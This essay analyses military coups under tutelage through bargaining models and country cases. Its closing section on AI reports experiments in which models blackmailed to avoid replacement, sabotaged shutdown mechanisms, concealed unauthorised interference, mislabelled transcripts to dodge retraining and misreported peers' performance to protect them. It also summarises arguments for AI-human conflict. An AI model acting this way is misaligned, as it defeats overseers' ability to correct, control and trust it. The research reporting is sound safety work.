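Officers may expect γ, a coup's chance of success, to fall. Civilians might replace the commanders around the capital, for example, or build up a rival police force. Suppose nobody plans to touch the army's privileges, but officers expect γ to drop from 0.5 to 0.2 in the next period and stay there. The government would then need to pay only 1.26 per period to keep them loyal, and would have little reason to pay more.

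A coup today is worth 18 to the officers, while their position in the next period will be worth only 12.6. To keep them loyal today, the government would have to pay them 6.66, more than twice what it can afford. Even a much smaller change would be enough, because with these numbers the government can no longer prevent a coup once officers expect γ to fall below about 0.43.

Officers who expect γ to fall therefore have a reason to act early, even if their current benefits are untouched. This may partly explain why threats to commanders, such as Sharif's dismissal of Musharraf, produced the fastest reactions in the six cases.

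Measures meant to protect a government from coups can provoke one before they take effect. Costa Rica's government avoided this problem when it disbanded its army in 1949, because a short civil war had already decimated the force. Acemoglu and colleagues credit the absence of an army with much of the country's later stability.

### Power that shifts too fast

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds the same logic in models of coups, civil wars, preventive wars and disputes between political parties. In each, two sides divide a stream of benefits but cannot commit to how they will divide it in future. Either side can use force to secure a share, which destroys some of the benefits, and the balance of power changes over time. Bargaining is certain to fail if the shift in power from one period to the next is worth more than what the two sides save by not fighting.

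To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose an army and a government share benefits of 1 per period, worth 10 in total when β is 0.9, and that fighting destroys a fifth of that total. If the army has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 from fighting now. To prevent a fight, the government can offer all of today's benefits, worth 1, plus a share of future benefits. But it cannot credibly promise to accept less in the next period than it could win by force.

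If the army's chance of winning falls to 40%, the government could win 4.8 by fighting in the next period, so it can credibly promise the army 5.2. That is worth 4.68 today, and with the 1 available now the offer comes to 5.68, which the army accepts. If the army's chance falls to 20%, the best credible offer is 4.24, and the army fights. The army fights whenever it expects its chance to fall below about 28%.

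That is a very large fall for a single period, and Powell concedes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that shifts of this size may seem implausible, partly because a side that sees its power declining can usually spend more on defending it. The soldiers in the earlier example reacted to a much smaller change because their coup disrupted only one period, whereas fighting here destroys a fifth of all the benefits. Officers who expect a coup to be quick and do little damage should therefore react to smaller losses of power.

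Powell also shows that this mechanism connects three causes of war described by the political scientist James Fearon. In a preventive war, a declining state attacks before its rival overtakes it. A state may also attack because striking first brings an advantage, so waiting shifts power to its opponent. Two states may also fight over a source of power, such as high ground on a border. Pakistan in 1999 had elements of all three, since whoever controlled the army's senior appointments would be stronger afterwards and both sides gained from surprise.

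Fearon found that disputes over sources of power need not lead to war if each concession changes the balance only slightly. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the other keeps deciding that a fight would not be worth it. War can follow when a single concession shifts the balance suddenly. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefits, one side's chance of winning must jump by at least d/(1−d) to make war certain. If fighting destroys a fifth, that is 25 percentage points. A new rule on military procurement is unlikely to shift the balance that much, but removing an entire high command might.

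The best statistical evidence for the mechanism comes from American state politics. Powell cites research by Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh, who found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies when they expected to lose control soon, since the rules would make their policies harder to reverse. Powell admits that this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak. A change in a few seats can transfer control of an American legislature, but it is less clear what would shift power so quickly between a cabinet and an army.

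One possibility is that a third group changes sides. Powell notes that existing models have only two actors, and that a realignment by a third could greatly alter the balance between them. An army might lose the protection of a palace, a court or an allied party without any change in its own strength.

### Miscalculation on both sides

Conflict can also begin because the two sides misjudge each other. In Powell's account of conflict between states, each side knows more than its opponent about its own strength and determination, and has a reason to exaggerate them. A government unsure what its opponent will accept can make a generous offer, which is more likely to keep the peace but concedes more, so the best offer usually carries some risk of refusal.

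The problem is probably severe under tutelage. Armies threaten more often than they act, so ministers see many threats that come to nothing and few that are carried out. Sharif had particular reason to be overconfident in 1999, because the previous army chief had left when told to.

Powell considers misjudgement a weak explanation for long wars, because opponents learn a good deal about each other in the first few years of fighting. This objection applies much less to coups, because most succeed or fail within days.

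Officers can misjudge civilians too. According to McMahon and Slantchev, the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that a coup can occur when an army believes the ruler has broken their agreement, because the army cannot see everything the government does. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that this happens often, since military budgets and regulations are usually visible and officers help to write them. But officers have more trouble observing what a government intends to do after the next election, and those intentions determine p.

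Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, studies rulers who depend on soldiers to suppress mass opposition. The army uses this dependence to demand autonomy and a say in policy, and threatens to intervene if the rulers break the deal. Svolik's model implies that intervention is most likely when the mass threat to the regime is intermediate, and his data on many countries support this.

A ruler who faces little opposition probably needs little help from the army, so the army has little bargaining power. A ruler who faces overwhelming opposition has strong reason to give the army whatever it asks for. Between these extremes, the army is important enough to make demands, but the ruler may still risk refusing some of them.

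If this reading is right, more disorder does not always make a coup more likely. Svolik's theory is about dictators, though, and elected governments under tutelage may behave differently. The six cases cannot resolve this, because coups occurred both during extreme violence in Turkey and during relative calm in Pakistan.

Interventions also tend to recur in the same countries. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, reports that soldiers helped remove or install about two-thirds of Latin American leaders between 1946 and 2008. Eastern Europe's communist rulers kept firm control of their armies for most of that time. If coups were mainly caused by misjudgement, one might expect politicians and officers to learn from earlier ones. The repetition suggests that there is usually a more lasting cause, but it does not show that the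 cause is a commitment problem.

### How a foreign enemy can make promises credible

In the basic model, soldiers distrust the government because it has no use for them. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a country that needs its army for defence. The government cannot disband the army while a foreign threat lasts, and in each period the threat has some chance of disappearing. The smaller that chance, the more believable the government's promise to keep paying soldiers. A real external threat thus makes democracy safer from its own army.

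The effect is large with the earlier numbers. A government that will be free to disband its army next period can prevent only coups with at most about a 17% chance of success. If the foreign threat instead has a 10% chance of ending each period, the government can prevent coups with up to about a 32% chance of success.

To prevent a coup that has even odds of success, the chance that the threat will end must be no more than one in 21. This is stricter than the one-in-six limit on abolition in the tutelage example, where the soldiers lost their privileges if a coup failed. Here the country still needs its army and has to keep it, so officers who expect to keep their jobs after a failed coup have less to lose by trying one.

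McMahon and Slantchev reach a similar conclusion, but their reason is that a general who seizes power must also fight the country's enemies. Suppose ruling is worth 1 to him, a coup has an even chance of success and attempting it reduces his payoff by 0.1. Without an enemy, his present position must be worth at least 0.4 to keep him loyal. With an enemy he has only a one-in-four chance of defeating, 0.1 is enough, because the enemy makes ruling much less attractive but doesn't reduce the loss from attempting a coup.

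The paper's argument holds only if the ruler and the general agree on how serious the threat is. A ruler who overestimates the threat will give the army more resources than it needs, and a general who knows the enemy is weak can use them for a coup.

Pakistan is a difficult case for both theories, since Ayub Khan, Zia and Musharraf all established military governments in a country with a powerful rival next door. But the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues helps explain why peace talks with India alarmed the army. A settlement would have made the army less necessary, so its officers would have had less reason to trust civilian promises about its future.

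### If military rule does not last

Acemoglu and colleagues treat military rule as permanent, a simplification they acknowledge and one that greatly affects the results. Suppose instead that a military government has a one-in-ten chance of falling each period, after which the soldiers become ordinary workers. In the worked example, the single payment needed to prevent a coup then drops from 9 to about 4.7. The government could also keep soldiers loyal under tutelage as long as the chance of abolition stayed below about 48% per period, compared with about 17% when military rule is permanent.

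Real officers who gave up power have usually fared better than the soldiers in this calculation. Turkey's commanders ruled for only about three years, but they left behind a constitution that protected the army's influence, so they lost much less by handing over the government. The true figures probably lie between these two cases. An army confident of writing a favourable settlement after a coup has more to gain from one than the length of its rule suggests.

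### If the army is divided

The model also treats soldiers as a group with identical interests. The online forum post *A brief explanation of the Myanmar coup* uses the commitment problem to explain the events of 2021. One reader added that many of the army's decisions seemed to stem from the personality and ambition of whoever led it at the time, but was unsure how this fitted with the post's account. The two explanations are compatible, because a commander may have his own commitment problem. His colleagues can promise to protect him after he retires, but he may doubt that they will keep the promise once he no longer commands troops.

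Powell describes something similar in disputes between states. If winning a war would help a ruling faction stay in power, it may choose to fight even though a settlement would be better for the country as a whole, because its rivals at home cannot commit to giving it a fair share after it loses office. Military leaders who are about to lose their command could reason the same way about a coup.

The formula's result depends on an officer's prospects. If a commander expects to go to prison after reform, his a is 0 instead of 1. With the other numbers unchanged, a single payment would have to be 13.5 to keep him loyal, but a permanent arrangement that he trusted would have to give him only 1.35 per period. That is less than the ordinary soldier's 1.8 because a failed coup would also leave him with nothing. His loyalty therefore depends much more on whether he believes the promise than on how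 generous it is.

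## How long tutelage lasts and what replaces it

In the formal models, tutelage can last indefinitely if officers trust the arrangement and civilians can afford to pay them enough. In practice, it has lasted from one year in Egypt to about 25 years in Turkey. Several arrangements ended in a coup, but Chile's civilians gradually removed the military's reserved powers by amendment, and Pakistan's army has recently gained formal powers without overthrowing the government.

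### Three meanings of "stable"

People who call a tutelary regime stable may mean that no coup occurs, that the army keeps its powers, or that the same rules stay in force. A country can have one without the others.

Pakistan has had no coup since 1999, and its army is at least as powerful as it was then. The president gained the power to dissolve the National Assembly in 1985, lost it in 1997, regained it in 2002 and lost it again in 2010. The army stayed influential throughout, so its influence cannot have depended on the president having that power.

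Chile's armed forces lost most of their political role in 2005, but the country still uses a heavily amended version of the constitution that Pinochet enacted in 1980, because voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023. Myanmar's 2008 constitution even survived a coup, since the generals who seized power in 2021 claimed to be applying it.

In *Militaries' roles in political regimes*, Croissant, Eschenauer and Kamerling note that coups and military regimes have become rarer, but studies of individual countries still find armies with considerable political influence. They built a dataset of armies' political roles to measure that influence directly.

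### How long each period lasted

Each period in the table starts when a government takes office under the arrangement and ends when the army stages a coup or loses its main means of control. The end dates for Turkey's second period and for Chile are matters of judgement, because both armies lost power gradually.

| Country | Period | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1961–1980 | Nearly 19 years | Coup |
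| Turkey | 1983–2007 | About 24 years | The government defied a military memorandum |
| Pakistan | 1988–1999 | Nearly 11 years | Coup |
| Pakistan | 2008– | 18 years so far | Continuing |
| Thailand | 2008–2014 | Just over 6 years | Coup |
| Thailand | 2019– | 7 years so far | Continuing, under altered rules |
| Myanmar | 2011–2021 | Nearly 10 years | Coup |
| Egypt | 2012–2013 | One year | Coup |
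| Chile | 1990–2005 | 15 years | Constitutional amendment |

Together these periods cover about 110 years and include five coups, or one every 22 years. If the risk were constant at that rate, a country would have a 63% chance of going ten years without a coup and a 40% chance of going twenty. The true risk under tutelage is probably lower, since five of these six countries are included because they had a coup.

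### Turkey and Chile: armies that lost their powers

Turkey's 1982 settlement served the officers well for some time. In February 1997 the commanders on the National Security Council presented a list of demands to Necmettin Erbakan, the country's first Islamist prime minister, and he resigned in June. This was displacement on Finer's scale. As in 1971, the commanders forced out a government without taking office themselves.

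The same method failed ten years later. On 27 April 2007, while parliament was voting on a new president, the general staff posted a statement on its website warning that it would defend secularism. The leading candidate was Abdullah Gül of the governing Justice and Development Party, which had Islamist roots. The government replied that the general staff answered to the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and called an early election. Gül's party won almost 47% of the vote in July, and the new parliament elected him president in August.

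Erdoğan could defy the army partly because he had a large majority and expected to win again, whereas Erbakan had depended on a fragile coalition. The army's formal position was also weaker by 2007. Turkey was trying to join the European Union, which wanted civilian control of the army, and in 2001 parliament had given civilians a majority on the National Security Council and made its decisions advisory.

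Civilians then removed what was left of the settlement. Voters ended the 1980 coup leaders' immunity in a 2010 referendum, and a court sentenced Evren to life imprisonment in 2014. Although the army had lost its tutelary powers, a faction of officers still attempted a coup in July 2016, which failed. The government blamed followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, many of whom reportedly expected to lose their posts at the promotions board that August. If these accounts are right, the attempt resembles Pakistan's 1999 coup, when officers also reacted quickly to a threat to their own positions.

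The end of tutelage did not make Turkey more democratic, either. Albertus and Menaldo argue in *How flawed constitutions undermine democracy* that resentment of the privileges protected by the 1982 constitution helped bring Erdoğan to power, and that he then dismantled other checks on the executive along with the military's vetoes. Taş reports in *Marching to the populist drum?* that countries with more populist leaders are less likely to have a military with veto power. This correlation could arise because such leaders push armies aside or because they do better where the army is already weak.

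Chile ended military tutelage more slowly and with much less damage. Pinochet gave up command of the army in March 1998, and British police arrested him in London that October at the request of a Spanish judge. In 2005 Congress abolished the appointed Senate seats, let the president dismiss the service commanders and reduced the National Security Council to an advisory body. The right voted for these changes. By then the governing coalition had gained some of the appointed seats, so the right had less reason to defend them.

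The armed forces' income from copper lasted much longer than these tutelary powers, because Congress did not repeal the copper law until 2019. Politicians apparently found it easier to end the military's influence over the government than to take away this income.

### Pakistan and Thailand: influence without a coup

Pakistan's parliament undid much of Musharraf's settlement in 2010, when the Eighteenth Amendment again abolished the president's power to dissolve the National Assembly. The army did not resist. Since 2008 it has let three parliaments serve all or nearly all of their terms, although no prime minister has lasted a full term. The Supreme Court removed two prime ministers, including Nawaz Sharif in 2017, and a third, Imran Khan, lost a vote of no confidence in 2022 after falling out with the generals.

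In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament greatly strengthened the army's formal position. The Twenty-seventh Amendment made the army chief head of all the armed forces, abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff and gave officers of the highest rank lifelong immunity from prosecution. The only serving officer of that rank was the army chief, Asim Munir. Prime Minister Shahbaz Sharif, whose government proposed the amendment, had gone to Washington in 1999 to ask for help preventing a coup.

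Pakistan's parliament gave the army the kind of legal protection that other armies have written for themselves after coups. A government that depends on the generals' goodwill is unlikely to provoke them, which may be the main reason the country has avoided a coup.

Thailand's junta relied on the Senate it had selected, whose members could vote for prime minister until 2024. In 2019 all but one of the 250 senators voted for Prayut. In 2023 the reformist party Move Forward won the most seats in the House and assembled a majority coalition, but only 13 senators supported its leader, Pita Limjaroenrat, who fell about 50 votes short. Pheu Thai, which the army had overthrown in 2014, then left the coalition and returned to office by forming a government with parties close to the former junta, on terms that most senators would accept.

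The Constitutional Court also dissolved Move Forward in August 2024 and removed two Pheu Thai prime ministers in just over a year. Anutin Charnvirakul, the leader of the conservative Bhumjaithai party, became prime minister in September 2025. His party went from 71 seats to 192 in the February 2026 election (Rattanarojmongkol 2026, *Weekly Insight #39*), and he formed a new government on 30 March with Pheu Thai as a partner.

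By then the junta's senators had left office. Their 200 successors cannot vote for prime minister, but they still appoint the heads of bodies such as the Constitutional Court and the Election Commission. In 2024 the candidates for the Senate chose its members from among themselves. In *Where We Stand on the Senate Collusion Case*, Lohatepanont (2026) believes no other country uses this method. The Straits Times' *More than 20 Thai senators accused of election fraud* reports that the winners included many former officials, soldiers and policemen, and many supporters of Bhumjaithai.

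In September 2026 the Election Commission accused 77 people, 26 of them serving senators, of colluding to fix the result. An earlier investigation had identified 229 suspects, including Anutin. The commission dropped the case against senior party figures after a key witness withdrew their testimony, according to Thai PBS World's *Scandals rock Bhumjaithai but fail to shake its hold on power*. Thai PBS World's *Will questionable EC rulings have implications for Thailand’s economy?* reports that protesters have responded by demanding a new constitution.

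Thailand's settlement has therefore survived in part, but a civilian party now seems to benefit from it more directly than the army does. Bhumjaithai is conservative, and the generals have shown no sign of objecting. They might have more reason to worry if a less friendly party gained the same influence over the Senate, since that party would also gain influence over the courts that have protected the army's allies.

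### Egypt and Myanmar: former commanders as presidents

In Egypt tutelage quickly gave way to rule by the coup's leader, al-Sisi, who left the army and won the 2014 presidential election. Constitutional amendments in 2019 allowed him to stay until 2030, made permanent the generals' right to approve the defence minister, and gave the armed forces a duty to protect the constitution and democracy. The army's new powers would matter more under a civilian president, so for now they mostly safeguard its position for when al-Sisi leaves.

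Myanmar's commander took much longer to reach the presidency. The army held a three-phase election from December 2025 without the NLD, which the junta's election commission had dissolved. The army's party dominated the result, and Min Aung Hlaing became president in April 2026. Fighting prevented voting in constituencies across 102 townships, nearly a third of the total. The Pioneer's *Myanmar’s president outlines policy road map, criticises ASEAN peace plan* (2026) reports that he has promised to hold elections there in 2027.

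The army and its ally together control parliament, as they did after 2011, but this time the army excluded its main opponent and does not control the whole country. *Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN ties* (2026) puts the civil war's death toll at more than 100,000. The president has said he hopes to end the fighting within his five-year term.

Foreign governments have nevertheless become friendlier. Daily Sabah's *World warms to Myanmar chief despite deadly strikes on hospitals* reports that the United States held talks with Myanmar in 2026 for the first time since the coup, and that several countries in the region have received its leaders. Min Aung Hlaing now has the office he was said to want. But the coup seems to have left the military as an institution worse off, because the army gave up a secure veto in a country it mostly controlled and has spent more than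 five years fighting to recover what it lost.

### What larger samples add

Six countries are too few to show how often tutelage ends in a particular way. Cross-country studies cover many more, but most are about something slightly different.

*Routes to Reform* (Kuehn and Croissant 2023), the study closest to this subject, measures civilian control in 66 democracies between 1974 and 2010, using the five areas of decision that Croissant applied elsewhere. New democracies generally did well at keeping officers out of two of these areas, political office and general policy. They made slower progress, if any, in the other three, internal security, national defence and military organisation, where reserved domains are usually found.

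Kuehn and Croissant tested eleven factors that might explain why some countries did better. Only the strength of civil society and economic development were statistically significant. A history of military intervention was not, which is encouraging for countries with powerful armies. But Sharan Grewal, who reviewed their book, notes that it leaves out democracies that survived only a year or two. Coups tend to come early, so the countries with the most dangerous armies may be missing from the sample. Such a rule would exclude a case like Egypt under Morsi.

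Kuehn and Croissant conclude that civilians should proceed gradually. Grewal is less sure, because some of the successful cases in their book moved fast. South Korea's president Kim Young-sam purged the army as soon as he took office, Spain made large changes after a failed coup, and Chile did so after Pinochet's arrest. Grewal suggests that success depends on being ready to act when an opportunity arises. The book does not test statistically whether governments that tried to impose control in bad conditions were more likely to fall. Such a test would bear most directly on the claim about curtailment.

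Albertus and Menaldo find that 80 of 122 transitions to democracy since 1800 took place under a constitution inherited from the dictatorship. Their *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* follows these 80 cases, in 49 countries, up to 2006. By then, the new democracy had amended or replaced the constitution in 50 cases, dictatorship had returned before any change in 8, and the constitution was unchanged in 22. Many of the changes were small. A separate count of larger changes includes 26 replacements but only 12 major amendments that reduced the old elite's advantages.

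Albertus and Menaldo estimate that the former dictator's death raised the yearly rate of constitutional change by 156%. They think the dictator gives the old regime's supporters someone to rally around. As a check, they looked at leaders who had held office briefly to organise elections, and found that their deaths made no detectable difference. Larger armies also went with slower change. By their coefficients, doubling the army's size relative to the population goes with a rate of change 15% to 31% lower, depending on the model, though some of these estimates are only weakly significant.

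These results only partly apply to tutelage, because the sample includes monarchies and communist regimes as well as juntas. Pinochet was still alive when Chile reformed its constitution in 2005, and so was Evren when Turkey's government faced down the army in 2007. But both had already lost their political influence, and a dictator's death may usually have the same effect.

Erica De Bruin studies coups in general, focusing on rulers who create rival forces, such as militias or presidential guards, to protect themselves from the regular army. Her data cover security forces in 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she found that rival forces make a coup less likely to succeed, mainly because they give some soldiers a reason to resist it. But creating a new rival force is associated with a higher risk of a coup attempt in the following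 year, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book (*#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*).

We would expect this if officers act early when they think a coup will soon become harder. However, De Bruin cannot rule out the opposite explanation, that rulers create rival forces because they already expect a coup. The theory also fits the details imperfectly. New militias and intelligence services were associated with more coup attempts, but new presidential guards were not, even though a guard would directly obstruct the plotters. Officers may resent some rivals more than others, or rulers may set up a guard too quickly for anyone to act first.

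Two newer studies are also about coups in general. *Coups and Constitutional Change* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) finds that a successful coup has a 42% chance of leading to a new constitution, and that most of these constitutions resemble those of other autocracies. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project at LSE, covers 150 countries over four decades and finds that rapid changes in political and economic conditions predict coups more reliably than long-run levels alone. Curtailing an army's powers abruptly is therefore plausibly riskier than doing it slowly, but the project was not designed to test this.

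### An equilibrium, a stage or a cycle?

The balance of power in Pakistan has been moving towards the army, which is some evidence against the idea that tutelage is a lasting equilibrium, in which neither side expects to gain by upsetting the arrangement. In an equilibrium, the balance should stay roughly where it is. Pakistan since 2008 is the best candidate among these cases, since civilians hold office and the generals get most of what they want.

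Tutelage might instead be a stage on the way to civilian rule, as in Chile, or military rule, as in Egypt. *Imperial Japan, civilian control, and democratic reversal* (Pida-Reese, 2026) shows that the move to military rule can happen without a sudden break. Japan had party governments for much of the period from 1905 to 1932, but civilians never secured control over the armed forces, and by the late 1930s the military had effectively subordinated them. Pakistan could be on a similar path. But every regime ends eventually, so calling tutelage a stage predicts little unless we can also say which way a country will go and roughly when.

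On a third reading, tutelage is part of a cycle. Officers seize power, write rules to prevent whatever went wrong last time, and leave. Civilians find a way around the rules, and the cycle repeats. This describes Turkey from 1960 to 1980 and Thailand from 2006 to 2014 very well. Pakistan's generals went through it too, though they amended the old constitution instead of writing a new one. Myanmar may be starting the cycle again, if its new government ever gives way to one that the army did not choose.

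The cycle is not inevitable, since by late 2026 Turkey had gone 46 years without a successful coup, Pakistan 27 and Thailand 12. Turkey's civilians became strong enough to ignore the army's threats, whereas Pakistan's have mostly stopped doing anything that would provoke a coup.

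## Whether the same reasoning applies to AI systems

A company or ministry that lets an AI system run a network, approve payments or write software may later want that authority back. The officers in Pakistan and Myanmar responded to a comparable threat by seizing power, but the explanation of why they did so relies on facts about soldiers that may not be true of software. It carries over to an AI system only if five conditions hold:

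1. The system has a lasting stake in keeping its authority.
2. It has a real chance of success if it resists.
3. It expects to lose the authority.
4. Its overseers cannot bind themselves to a bargain that would satisfy it.
5. Many copies of it can act together, as a commander and his troops can.

These conditions concern only the danger of withdrawing authority. The armies of Turkey and Egypt staged coups when nobody was curtailing their powers, and an AI system could likewise do harm for reasons unrelated to losing authority.

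### Goldstein's bargaining argument

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory behind the commitment problem to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He starts from three premises about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human labour across much of the economy. Such systems would have goals that conflict with people's, could reason about what an opponent will do, and would have roughly human-level power. He defends the first premise partly on the grounds that training instils goals only indirectly, so they may differ from what the developers intended. He also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that more power and resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to want them.

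Goldstein accepts that both sides would normally prefer a deal to a destructive fight, but he thinks AI systems and humans could easily fail to reach one. They may disagree about who would win, because test scores are a poor guide to the outcome of a conflict and there are no earlier conflicts between them to learn from. People may not even try to bargain if they assume that a machine could never win. AI systems are also likely to become more capable, perhaps suddenly, so people could not trust them to keep a deal once they were strong enough to demand a better one. If fighting began, it might be hard to limit. Human armies can agree to spare civilians because each side has civilians of its own, but AI systems may have nothing equivalent.

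Goldstein's argument about the off switch is the most relevant to rollback. He expects compromise over it to be unusually difficult because a system that lets people turn it off becomes weaker in every later dispute. Control of senior appointments in Pakistan's army was a similar source of power. But Goldstein probably overstates the difficulty, since he accepts Fearon's finding that rational opponents can often avoid war when power shifts gradually. Overseers who withdraw one permission at a time may not change the balance of power enough to make resistance worthwhile.

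Officers in Pakistan and Myanmar had reason to act soon because their position was about to get worse. In Goldstein's account, by contrast, AI is growing stronger, so it would usually gain by waiting unless it expected people to strike first. A particular model may not gain by waiting, because its developer may replace it within months even as AI in general becomes more powerful. Whether this gives the model a reason to resist depends on its goals. If its successor would pursue the same goals equally well, the model would lose little by being replaced.

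A more basic objection is that bargaining theory may not apply to AI. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* compared an AI catastrophe to a hurricane or an asteroid, since nobody can negotiate with either. Goldstein concedes that the theory doesn't apply to systems far stronger than people, which would lose little by fighting. A system that people can switch off at will also has nothing to bargain with. His theory covers the systems in between, and if capabilities grow as fast as he fears, AI may not stay in that range for long.

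He also assumes that both sides act rationally and leaves out special interests within states. That omission matters a great deal for rollback, because the firms that profit from an AI system are a special interest.

The condition about overseers is the easiest of the five to meet, because developers can retrain or delete a model whatever they have promised. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that existing legal institutions are unprepared for conflict between people and AI systems. Some proposals would make promises and payments to these systems more credible. But a broken promise can provoke resistance only if the system wanted what was promised, so the commitment problem depends on whether AI systems have a stake in the outcome.

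### Tests of whether models resist replacement

Experiments on this question became widely known in 2025, when the AI developer Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*. The study placed models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model facing shutdown and replacement could try to prevent it by threatening to expose an engineer's affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

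Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. In the technical version of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat and included almost no tasks in which the model used tools. They think that, without better guidance, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

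If they are right, the blackmail was weak evidence that the model had a lasting stake in staying switched on. A model that copies a fictional villain could still do real damage, but better training might be enough to stop it.

The perfect scores also warrant some caution. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios very similar to the test lowered its blackmail rate without improving its behaviour on other tests. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had received this kind of training, but later Claude models had not.

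Researchers also disagree about why some AI models interfere with being shut down. *Existential Indifference* (2026) summarises tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, that covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, at rates of up to 97% even when explicitly told not to. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that the models might have been responding to conflicting instructions rather than pursuing survival. The explicit instruction weakens this reply, but a model that has learned above all to complete tasks might still put the task first.

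*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this ambiguity by comparing each model with itself. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the model recommends whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better on average. It answers once as the current system and once as the replacement, with identical figures. The model shows self-preservation bias if it recommends keeping the current system when answering as that system, but recommends replacing it when answering as the replacement.

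Of the 23 models tested, 13 showed this bias in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. The bias was strongest when the improvement was under two percentage points. Models often cited switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned when they played the current system, but dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement. The bias persisted even when the current system was a known security risk.

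Small changes in wording had large effects. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 showed the bias in 76.6% of scenarios, but in only 32.1% when instructed to accept replacement. Describing the new system as a further-trained version of the old one lowered that model's rate from 76.6% to 67.9%, and halved the rate, from 33.2% to 16.7%, in a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering. This is some evidence that a model resists less when its successor is presented as a continuation of itself.

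But the test measures advice a model gives in an assigned role, and the model loses nothing when it answers. It may be arguing for whichever side it was given. A low score is ambiguous too. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including some with lower reported scores, so it may have been deferring instead of weighing the evidence. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes the more general point that a model's choice to keep running in a constrained test does not show that it has self-preservation as a goal.

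### When a model expects retraining

Some newer models seem to act more on behalf of values than for their own survival. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested 14 models from six developers in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI research agent had objected to an experiment on another model out of concern for that model's welfare, and the project lead had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Other models almost never concealed their actions, but many intervened openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs.

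A second experiment is more informative because it changed only what the model expected to happen. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. They asked other models whether it had complied, which it plainly had not. In one version, they told the judge that developers would use transcripts marked "non-compliant" to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time. When they attached the same penalty to transcripts marked "compliant", its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

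This is the clearest evidence that expecting a loss can change what a model does. The loss concerned how future models would behave, so the closest parallel is an officer who fears for the army as an institution rather than for his own job. Judges from other developers made far fewer errors (GPT-5.5's error rate was 11.1%, for example), but the comparison is unfair to Claude because all the transcripts showed refusals that a Claude model was especially likely to approve of.

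Giving the judges a formal way to decline also helped. Mythos Preview's error rate dropped to 4.4%, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong answer 26.7% of the time. Similarly, armies that had other ways to argue their case tended to tolerate more. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that an AI system with an approved way to object may be less likely to use an unapproved one.

Artificial scenarios can overstate or understate how badly models behave. Researchers who search for bad behaviour tend to find settings that produce it, and Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by the rates they report. Models that detect a test may also behave better than they otherwise would. The reasoning version of Qwen3 showed a self-preservation bias of 19.7% when its instructions mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 33.2% when they did not. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in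 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test, and it concealed its interference slightly more often in those runs than in the others.

An AI system may get no warning that it is about to lose authority. A developer can change its permissions between one task and the next, whereas a prime minister cannot keep an army chief's dismissal secret for long. But agents that read company email or help train their successors may well find out in advance.

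### The chance of success and the help of copies

None of these experiments shows that a model could defeat a determined attempt to remove it. Developers control the computers their models run on and can usually cut off access. In the transcript Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Gemini admitted interfering when the project lead asked direct questions.

However, an AI system could make a rollback fail without taking over a government. Musharraf's colleagues had to control the capital within hours, but a model that judges training data could preserve behaviour it favours just by giving wrong answers. With current systems, this is much more plausible than a takeover, especially where people rely on AI to check other AI.

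Goldstein argues that AI systems could act together without a government of their own. They might begin with strikes at the companies that use them, then pool money and protect one another from attack. This is speculation about future systems, but there is some evidence that current models will break rules to help each other.

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models on tasks that could lead to another AI agent being shut down. Without being asked, all eight sometimes protected the other agent, for example by misreporting its performance. They did so more often, at rates of up to 99%, when the agent had a record of cooperating with them. They also protected themselves more strongly when another agent was present.

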